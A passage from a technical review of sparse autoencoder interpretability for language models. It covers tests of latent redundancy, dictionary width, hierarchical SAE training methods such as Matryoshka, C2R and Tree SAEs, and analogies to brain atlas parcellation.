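Zhang and Wang came close to it with two latents from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose". The two latents' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of tokens, the latents fired on 316 and 57 respectively, but both fired on only 7. Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal length, to 18 prompts on which neither latent was active. Both directions raised the score of "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the two sets of output changes had a cosine of 0.94. If the effects were equally large, that cosine would correspond to a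 ratio of about 0.11.

The two latents look nearly interchangeable for predicting the noun that follows. But the test covered only one pair on one family of prompts, in places where neither latent normally fires. Someone studying how the network tracks ownership should repeat it on text with possessives, because two directions with a decoder cosine of 0.74 could still differ in a way that matters there.

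### Details that can change the answer

The strength of a push matters because networks respond nonlinearly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses pushes of a quarter of the latent's standard deviation in each direction and divides the difference between the two outputs by the total distance. With the earlier function $F(z) = z + 9z^3$, whose slope at zero is 1, pushes of 0.25 give an estimate of 1.56, while pushes of 1 give 10. *Many Are My Names* instead sets the strength by the latent's peak activation, a convention for getting readable text. Two latents may be interchangeable under small pushes but not under large ones, so the test should include the strength that people will use.

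The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the comparison. If someone compares the network's original activation with a reconstruction that lacks one latent, the difference includes everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. Hoang and colleagues avoid this when measuring accuracy by adding the original error back after the ablation. When measuring output changes, they compare two reconstructions that differ only in the ablated latent.

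A group may also affect behavior that it should leave alone. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this on artificial data by dividing the drop in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. The same ratio could show when a group is too large. Suppose that ablating three latents lowers the target by 3.0 and changes other outputs by 0.5 on average, for a ratio of 6. If ablating a fourth latent as well raises these figures to 3.1 and 1.0, the ratio falls to 3.1, and the fourth latent probably does not belong in the group.

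Results for one dictionary may not hold for another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes that a latent can have the right direction but never fire when its feature is present. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers latents that fire on a single token in six language models. The latent for a given token could be necessary in one kind of SAE and redundant in another kind trained on the same network.

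### One latent with many effects

An obvious way to compare two latents is to ablate each one wherever it fires and see whether the average effects match. This assumes that each latent has a characteristic effect, which Hoang and colleagues found to be rare. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and computed the average cosine between the resulting output changes:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

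Here $\Delta_a$ is the change in the output scores in context $a$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. A value of $C$ near 1 means the latent has the same effect in every context. Low values have several possible causes. For example, if half the effects point one way and half point the opposite way, $C$ is about 0, even though all the effects lie on a single line. The team therefore also looked for such lines, clusters of effects, and effects that vary within a few dimensions.

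One study tested latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such latents with enough data across three SAEs, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. Effects with some low-dimensional structure were more common, at 14% of the latents in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the Top-K SAE and 30% in the third. Of 239 latents selected for copying, labeling, rule completion and translation, only three had a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps the network copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to make different words more likely each time.

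Few latents counted as consistent partly because the thresholds were strict. More than half of the 10,632 latents fitted none of the categories, but that doesn't mean their effects were scattered. The experiment also covered only one layer of one network. Still, it gives a strong reason to compare latents in the same contexts. If one latent's effects in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.4, then a cosine of 0.4 between two latents that fire in different contexts is no evidence that they differ. Swapping and steering allow same-context comparisons even for latents that never fire together, such as the children of a clean split.

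### The atomic interpretable unit evaluation

Intervention tests are expensive, so it helps to know which latents to test first. Zhang and Wang's evaluation of more than 600 SAEs offers some guidance. They start from what an explanation needs: if someone divides the credit for an output among latents, each latent should be an "atomic interpretable unit", a basic item that needs no further breakdown. They derive five criteria from this:

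- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The latents cover all the concepts.
- Each latent represents one concept.
- No latent is dead (never meaningfully active).
- Few latents are active on any one input.

Most evaluations weight all latents equally, although some latents contribute far more activation than others. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation, and compared the top quarter with the rest.

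To check whether a latent represents one concept, researchers had a language model write an explanation of it. A language model then ranked three texts by how strongly they activate the latent, using only the explanation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The average score was 61.8% for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and was 5 to 6 points for the Top-K and BatchTopK types. The Gated and JumpReLU types showed no significant gap.

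Dominant latents were also more redundant by the usual measure. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many partners with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as the average active latent. Zhang and Wang describe one cause, which they call feature sharding: several latents write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. For example, one might stand for color in text about clothes and another for color in text about cars. An explanation would then attribute the network's behavior to the context when the network was using color.

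A high cosine does not make a pair redundant, as the pronoun latents show. The researchers also had the contexts of some pairs judged twice, without revealing which pairs had close directions. Both judgments found two subclasses of one parent in 13.3% of the pairs that had close directions and fired on largely separate tokens, and in 3.3% of comparable pairs with distant directions. There was too little evidence to judge most pairs. Zhang and Wang stress that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use. It makes sense to start intervention tests with the dominant latents, because suspicious pairs are more common among them and a wrong merge there distorts more of the reconstruction.

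### How brain maps fail to match

Brain mappers have learned that a division suited to one purpose can fail badly for another. In *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009) applied eight atlases to the same brain. On average, a region in one atlas overlapped about five regions in another, and some pairs of atlases agreed no better than random divisions would. Part of the disagreement came from aligning the atlases with the brain. The team deliberately left this in because researchers face the same problem in practice.

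Names were a poor guide to which regions matched across atlases. Only 33% of one atlas's "Superior Temporal" region lies inside another atlas's "Superior Temporal Gyrus", while 36% lies inside the second atlas's "Middle Temporal Gyrus". In the other direction, 71% of the "Superior Temporal Gyrus" lies inside "Superior Temporal". Two latents with the same label may match no better than these two regions. Because overlap can differ by direction, the team reports it both ways, which would also suit latents. If 95% of one latent's activity falls on tokens where a second latent fires, but only 20% of the second's activity falls on tokens where the first fires, the first is probably a narrower part of the second.

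Different measurements can disagree about where a single brain area lies. *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* compares two areas in Glasser's atlas with the same areas located by showing people moving images. The median overlap was 43% for one area and 11% for the other. The mismatch had no consistent direction across people, so moving the atlas's borders would not have fixed it.

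### Parcels that change with the task

Constable argues that choosing the right atlas would not solve the problem, because functional parcels themselves change with the task. The effect persists with smaller parcels, in atlases with up to 5,000 regions. In Constable's view, different tasks can activate different subsets of cells within any unit larger than a single neuron.

A simple case illustrates the critics' reply that the algorithm may exaggerate a small change. Suppose three tight groups of equal size lie on a line at 0, 1.0 and 2.1, and k-means must return two clusters. It joins the first two groups. If the middle group moves to 1.1, k-means joins the last two instead, so a shift of 0.1 moves a third of the locations into a different cluster.

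Constable answers that connectivity also changes inside fixed parcels, whose boundaries the algorithm does not redraw. Part of the evidence comes from *Inside Information*, in which Luo and Constable found that connections within regions vary systematically enough to classify tasks and identify people, and that this holds across different atlases.

This answer shows that something real changes, but not that the borders move. Suppose the correlation within a parcel falls from 0.8 to 0.6 during a task, while the correlation across its border stays at 0.2. The parcel has become less uniform, but its border is still in the best place. A direct test would be to make a map for each task from half of that task's scans, then check whether it fits the other half better than the maps for other tasks do.

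Other studies emphasize stability. Kieliba, Madugula and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands*, had people perform a task continuously during the scan and concluded what their title states. *Static and dynamic functional connectome reveals reconfiguration profiles of whole-brain network* likewise describes a fairly stable overall architecture, with smaller but significant changes between rest and tasks. Both results can be compatible with Constable's, since large networks may persist while the connections inside their regions change.

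Averaging over a region can hide such changes. *Supervised brain node and network construction under voxel-level functional imaging* examines one region of a 268-region atlas, with 364 voxels and 66,066 connections between pairs of them. Stronger connections went with higher cognitive scores in 56% of pairs and with lower scores in 44%, with correlations of up to 0.12. The split alone is weak evidence, because about half the pairs would be negative even with no real relationship. But if some of the positive and negative correlations are real, they would cancel in an average over the region. The effects of two latents that push the output in opposite directions would likewise cancel in a group average.

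### Stating the scope of a merge

A merge that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and a pooled test can miss this. In an invented example, 95% of the test text is news, where swapping two latents gives a ratio $R$ of 0.1. The other 5% is computer code, where the ratio is 0.9. If removing the latent has equally large effects in both, the pooled ratio is

$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14.$$

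The merge would do almost as much damage on code as deleting the latent, even though it looks acceptable overall. Reporting the ratio separately for each kind of text would reveal the problem.

As with brain parcels, the method can produce part of an apparent change. The matches that Suvorikova and colleagues computed between two dictionaries depend on how much each latent is used and on which latents fire together. The smallest model's dictionaries disagreed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. To find out why, the team recomputed the matches, changing one of these factors at a time. Changes in usage accounted for about 64% of the difference, and changes in which latents fired together accounted for the other 36%. Only the latter suggest that the latents relate to each other differently on the new topic. In GPT-2 small, the two effects partly canceled, so a grouping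 may not carry over to a new topic even when the total difference is small.

Brain researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on their map of the brain by repeating the analysis with a different kind of map. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity* first used Schaefer's map, which comes from people who were awake, and then a map based on the brain's folds, which anesthesia cannot move. Similarly, a latent's decoder direction stays the same whatever text the network reads. If a conclusion holds both for latents grouped by co-activation and for latents grouped by decoder direction, it is less likely to depend on the text used to form the groups. It could still depend on the SAE, since both groupings use its latents.

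A record of a merge should name the network, layer, SAE, kinds of text, behavior and range of steering strengths that the test covered. Under other conditions, going back to the original latents is safer until someone has repeated the test there.

### Choosing the width by the task

If the right grouping depends on the purpose, the right dictionary width may too. Probing results on width are mixed. Absorption increases with width, which favors narrower dictionaries, but in Peng and colleagues' tests, single latents detected categories best in very wide dictionaries, which also had a higher L0. Comparing widths is informative only if each width has a suitable L0.

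Width should matter less when a probe can use many latents. After a clean split, a probe can recover all of the parent by adding up the children, but a probe limited to one latent may lose most of it. Similarly, Constable notes that models predicting behavior from brain connectivity often add many connections into one score, and that such models are mostly insensitive to the choice among atlases with about 200 to 400 regions.

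Steering results offer less help, partly because the number of latents selected depends heavily on the type of SAE, even at a fixed width. Hoang and colleagues used a benchmark method that searches for the smallest set of latents that can change which country the network places a city in. At a width of about 65,000, it selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE (a type that learns nested dictionaries) and 2,828 in the Top-K SAE. These counts therefore don't show how many country features the network has.

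For some tasks, it is best not to use a dictionary. Zhang and Wang cite several studies in which SAE latents did worse than supervised methods, which learn from labeled examples of the concept. Hoang and colleagues cite similar results for steering. Someone who already knows the concept and has labeled examples can train a probe on them instead. Dictionary width matters more in exploratory work, where the goal is to find concepts nobody has labeled.

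When a dictionary is the right tool, it is reasonable to train dictionaries of several widths, each with more than one seed, fix how many latents the task may use, and compare the results on the same documents. If accuracy is 0.800, 0.840 and 0.845 at three increasing widths and varies by 0.01 between seeds, the middle width is enough. The final score should come from documents that were not used to choose the width.

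### One correct set of units or a choice by purpose

Researchers who seek one correct set of units can point out that a network's weights are fixed, so whether its later layers respond differently to "L" and "l" does not depend on why someone is asking. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that a unique set can exist under stated conditions, and many latents do persist across widths. Zhang and Wang add that credit for an output has a clear meaning only if latents and concepts match one to one. Some concepts go missing or share a latent when there are too few latents, and some latents are dead or duplicates when there are too many.

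A common set of units would also let researchers combine their findings. The eight brain atlases don't share one, so a result about "Superior Temporal" in one atlas is weak evidence about the region with nearly the same name in another. Researchers who are free to choose the resolution can also easily pick, after seeing the results, whichever one supports the conclusion they favor.

People who choose features by purpose can reply that nobody knows how to recognize the correct set. Zhang and Wang define the target concepts at a chosen level of detail. They say that finding such a set in a real language model would require latents at a level of detail people can verify and a dictionary width close to the true number of concepts, and that both are hard to confirm. Brain mappers have looked for a single map for over a century without agreeing on one, yet maps at several resolutions have been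 useful. A grouping chosen for a purpose can also clearly fail a test of its performance on new data, while claims to have found the true units often lack such a test.

Separating the distinctions a network makes from those a researcher needs resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose that swapping the "L" and "l" latents disrupts capitalization but not spelling. The network then distinguishes between them, but a researcher who studies only spelling can ignore the difference.

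The two sides still disagree about latents for combinations that the network never treats as a unit. A "red triangle" latent may detect red triangles very well even if the network represents only "red" and "triangle". Someone building a detector has no reason to reject this latent, but someone explaining how the network works would be wrong to include it.

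## Training dictionaries that keep broad and specific units

Several of the tests described so far can lead researchers to keep both a general latent and its more specific children. Ordinary SAE training discourages this because a general latent that fires alongside its children adds to the sparsity penalty. Changing the training can preserve both levels and reduce some of the merging done by hand, but the person training the SAE then has to make choices about the levels.

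### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to rebuild the input on their own. For their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, each training step went as follows:

1. Encode a batch of tokens and keep only the strongest activations across the whole batch (a rule called BatchTopK).
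2. Rebuild each input from the first 2,048 latents alone, and measure the error.
3. Add the next group of latents and measure the error again, until all 65,536 are in use.
4. Add up the errors and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad M = \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}.$$

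The earlier example with "starts with S" and "short" shows why this discourages absorption when the S latent is in the first level and the "short" latent is in a later one. With absorption of degree $\delta$, the S latent has activation $1-\delta$ on "short", so the first level's squared error there is $1+\delta^2$. Full absorption doubles this error from 1 to 2. If there are two levels, each with a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, the total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$ instead of $\delta = 1$, so a weak penalty leaves little absorption. But if both latents are in the same level, the new loss does not discourage absorption between them.

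On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and needed an average of one latent for each first letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. On models trained only on chess or Othello games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at high L0.

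The user still has to choose the number of levels, their sizes and their weights in the loss. Bussmann and colleagues found that three levels gave better predictions than five but caused more absorption. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions much worse and the latents harder to explain. Giving larger groups more weight also improved predictions but increased absorption. Hedging can occur in the first level because it is a narrow dictionary, but the later levels counteract this because a mixed latent worsens their reconstructions too.

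### Keeping a core across training runs

Matryoshka training doesn't ensure that the same general latents return in the next run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds a selection step to address this. After training, it scores each latent $j$ in the first level on each token by

$$\lvert a_j \; g \cdot d_j \rvert,$$

where $a_j$ is the latent's activation, $d_j$ is its decoder direction scaled to length one, and $g$ is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with the network's activations. The method takes the 99th percentile of each latent's scores and keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total. The next run starts with the encoder directions of this core frozen and everything else reset.

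The last two of seven such runs on Gemma-2-2B had 197 selected latents in common. New SAEs built around a frozen core of these latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and were better at changing one fact about a word without changing others. At the lowest L0 values, however, explanations of their latents became much less accurate. SAEs built around a frozen random core of the same size almost stopped using it during training, so the selected directions were useful.

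A feature's survival across rounds is weaker evidence than its reappearance in independent runs, because each run started with the frozen directions from the previous one. The core was also exempt from the sparsity limit during selection. Few features survived at an L0 of 20 to 80, and many more did at 160 or 320. Seven rounds of training take a lot of compute, so the method seems worthwhile mainly for someone who plans to train many SAEs on the same layer.

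### Penalizing a feature spread over several latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the dictionary without levels and add a penalty. "C2R" stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over a batch of tokens, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. The penalty is the average over all latents of

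$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert\big).$$

The length of a list grows with the square root of the sum of squares, so it is cheaper to add activity to a latent that is already active on many tokens than to one that is active on few. In an invented batch, 100 tokens start with S and 20 of them are "short", with both features at strength 1. The ordinary sparsity penalty and the new one then favor opposite solutions:

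| Degree of absorption | Sum of activations | $\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert$ | $\rho_{ij}^2$ | C2R penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.0 | 14.47 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 114.4 | 14.14 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Full | 108.3 | 15.27 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

The third column is lowest at one third, so minimizing the lengths alone would leave some absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that absorption raises the sum of lengths only above a certain degree, and report that 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined were above it. In this example, the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ removes the remaining absorption by making the penalty zero for perpendicular directions.

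The table below gives averages over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions without considering activations. The prediction score is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's output unchanged.

| SAE | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
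| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate in these runs is about half of C2R's, although the paper describes C2R's as the best. C2R had the lowest rate on Qwen3-8B, where every method was below 1%. C2R's advantage is reducing absorption without measurably worsening predictions, though the Matryoshka SAE also worsens them very little on this measure. The differences in splitting are too small to favor any method.

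Users of C2R must choose the strength of its penalty. Jin and colleagues used 5, because at 10 absorption fell further but predictions got worse. The penalty can also act on latents that should stay similar. For example, C2R would push apart the latent for "they" and the latent for "he" and "she", or shift activity between them, even though the network needs both. The team acknowledges this risk for distinct features with moderately similar directions.

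### Extracting features one at a time

Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, finds activations in sequence instead of all at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around it. Starting with the residual $r$ equal to the input, minus a constant, the encoder repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction $d$, with length one, has the largest dot product with $r$.
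2. Add this dot product to the latent's activation.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution, so that $r$ becomes $r - (d \cdot r)\,d$.

Suppose an input contains a parent direction at strength 2 and a child direction at strength 1, and the two are perpendicular. A sibling of the child is also perpendicular to the parent but has a cosine of 0.5 with the child. An encoder that takes dot products would give the sibling an activation of 0.5, even though it is absent from the input. Matching pursuit subtracts the parent, then the child, which leaves nothing to assign to the sibling.

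The training loss is just the reconstruction error after a fixed number of steps, which the user chooses. Users can also add steps after training, and this never increases the error.

On artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities between siblings. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated parents from children but gave siblings directions that pointed away from one another. When the siblings were very similar, matching pursuit also failed.

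*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with less favorable results. It tests SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on artificial data made from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with two thirds of the features arranged in 128 trees. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstructions but worsened its recovery of the features, so it was fitting accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, but as feature detectors their latents averaged an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the correct labels.

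*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary Top-K SAE on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit is therefore a poor choice for preserving general latents in language models, however well it reconstructs.

### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE has levels but doesn't record which latent is whose child. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns a parent to each latent below the top level, or leaves it without one, and sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is off:

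$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active, or } i \text{ has none} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level. The initial assignment of children to parents may be poor, so training regularly moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parents with high accumulated error relative to their current number of children.

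On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed better. But they also had many more dead latents than other SAEs, because a child latent has no effect while its parent is off. The user chooses the number of levels and their sizes.

### Whether the hierarchy comes from the network

These methods might impose a hierarchy on a network that has none, because a Matryoshka SAE always has a first level. Suppose features A and B are independent, with A present on 30% of inputs and B on 5%. If the first level has room for only one latent, then ignoring hedging, the average error is 0.05 with A there and 0.30 with B. Training therefore puts A first, even though B is not a kind of A. A latent's level reflects how much it helps reconstruction, which depends on frequency and strength as well as generality.

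The tree's links need checking too. Researchers often identify a parent by coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent also fires. In a Tree SAE, coverage between assigned pairs is perfect by construction, so it is no evidence that the link is meaningful. Cao and colleagues show that coverage also misleads elsewhere. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, its children included a latent for political words such as "Republican", because the time latent also fired very weakly on those words. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens with no clear meaning and seemed to be the parent of almost every other latent.

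As a second condition, they train a probe to detect when the child fires, then check that the decoder directions of parent and child are both close to the probe's direction. If the parent is $v_1$ and the child adds a perpendicular $v_2$, the probe should point roughly along $v_1 + v_2$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The political latent failed this test. The Tree SAE had more passing pairs than other SAEs, but some of its pairs still failed. Because the probe's labels come from the SAE's own child latent, passing shows that the two latents fit together but doesn't show that the network uses the category.

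The first-letter results are better evidence because "starts with S" is a real category regardless of what the SAE learns. They show that Matryoshka training can preserve a real parent, but they provide little evidence about the thousands of other latents in the SAE's first level. The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* contains real hierarchies, but Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy's depth, so the lead may have causes other than a good match to the hierarchy.

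Someone who suspects that training imposed the hierarchy can retrain with different level sizes and seeds and see whether the same parent keeps the same children. An ordinary SAE with a higher L0 is another useful comparison, since the general "a" latent reappeared in one trained without a nested loss. The most direct test is to ablate the parent on tokens where a child is active. If this removes the general behavior and leaves the specific one, the network uses the two levels separately on those tokens.

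### Nested brain atlases

Brain mappers also publish maps at several resolutions, but these are not always nested. Schaefer and colleagues separately made maps with 100 to 1,000 parcels, so a parcel in the 400-parcel map need not be a union of parcels in the 800-parcel map. Users have to work out how the parcels correspond, as they would with the units of SAEs trained separately at different widths.

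In *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping*, Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues (2024) instead linked the levels. They made a map with 68 regions from seven sets of task data, then merged regions with similar activity into 32 and finally into four broad domains, one of which covers movement. Every border in a coarse map is therefore also a border in the finer ones, and results at different levels are easy to compare. But a misplaced fine border can carry over into the coarse map.

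To choose the finest level, the team tested maps with 10 to 68 regions on datasets not used to build the maps. The group map predicted borders best with 20 regions, but maps adapted to individuals kept improving up to 68, so the team started from 68. They describe the group map's results at 20 and 68 as not significantly different but report a p-value of 0.0063, which would normally count as significant.

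The atlas builds its broad regions by merging small ones, while a Matryoshka SAE trains broad and specific latents together. Merging would work for latents after a clean split, but after absorption the merged group would also have to include what remains of the general latent.

### Probabilities in place of hard borders

The cerebellar atlas uses a statistical model that Zhi, Shahshahani and colleagues (2025), in *A hierarchical Bayesian brain parcellation framework for fusion of functional imaging datasets*, describe in detail. For each location $i$, it gives the probability of belonging to each region $k$ in a particular person:

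$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(\eta_{ik} + \ell_{ik})}{\sum_j \exp(\eta_{ij} + \ell_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_{ik}$ is how often the location belongs to region $k$ across people, and $\ell_{ik}$ measures how well the person's own data fit that region. If the group gives region 1 a probability of 0.7 and region 2 a probability of 0.3, but the person's data are four times as likely under region 2, the probability of region 2 rises to $1.2/1.9$, or 0.63. Each dataset has its own noise estimate, so cleaner data count for more. With only 10 minutes of scans per person, the individual maps outperformed group atlases.

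For latents, the group part could come from SAEs trained with other seeds, and the individual part from the SAE under study. A latent might then have a 0.63 probability of belonging to the base64 group, and a researcher could include it in a detector but leave it out when steering. Nobody appears to have fitted such a model to latents. Doing so would first require matching latents between SAEs, whereas anatomy already provides a rough alignment between brains.

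Soft membership could also mean that a latent belongs to more than one group. The probabilities in the formula above add up to 1 because each location has exactly one true region, and they measure uncertainty about which one it is. The formula would give a "blue square" latent 0.5 for the blue group and 0.5 for the square group, the same as a latent that belongs to only one of them but is equally likely to belong to either. Estimating a separate probability for each group would avoid this, because both could then be close to 1.

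The model also multiplies evidence from different sessions as if it were independent, but decoder angles and co-activation from one SAE are not independent. If both reflect the same fourfold evidence, counting them separately makes it sixteenfold and raises the probability in the example from 0.63 to 0.87 without any new information.
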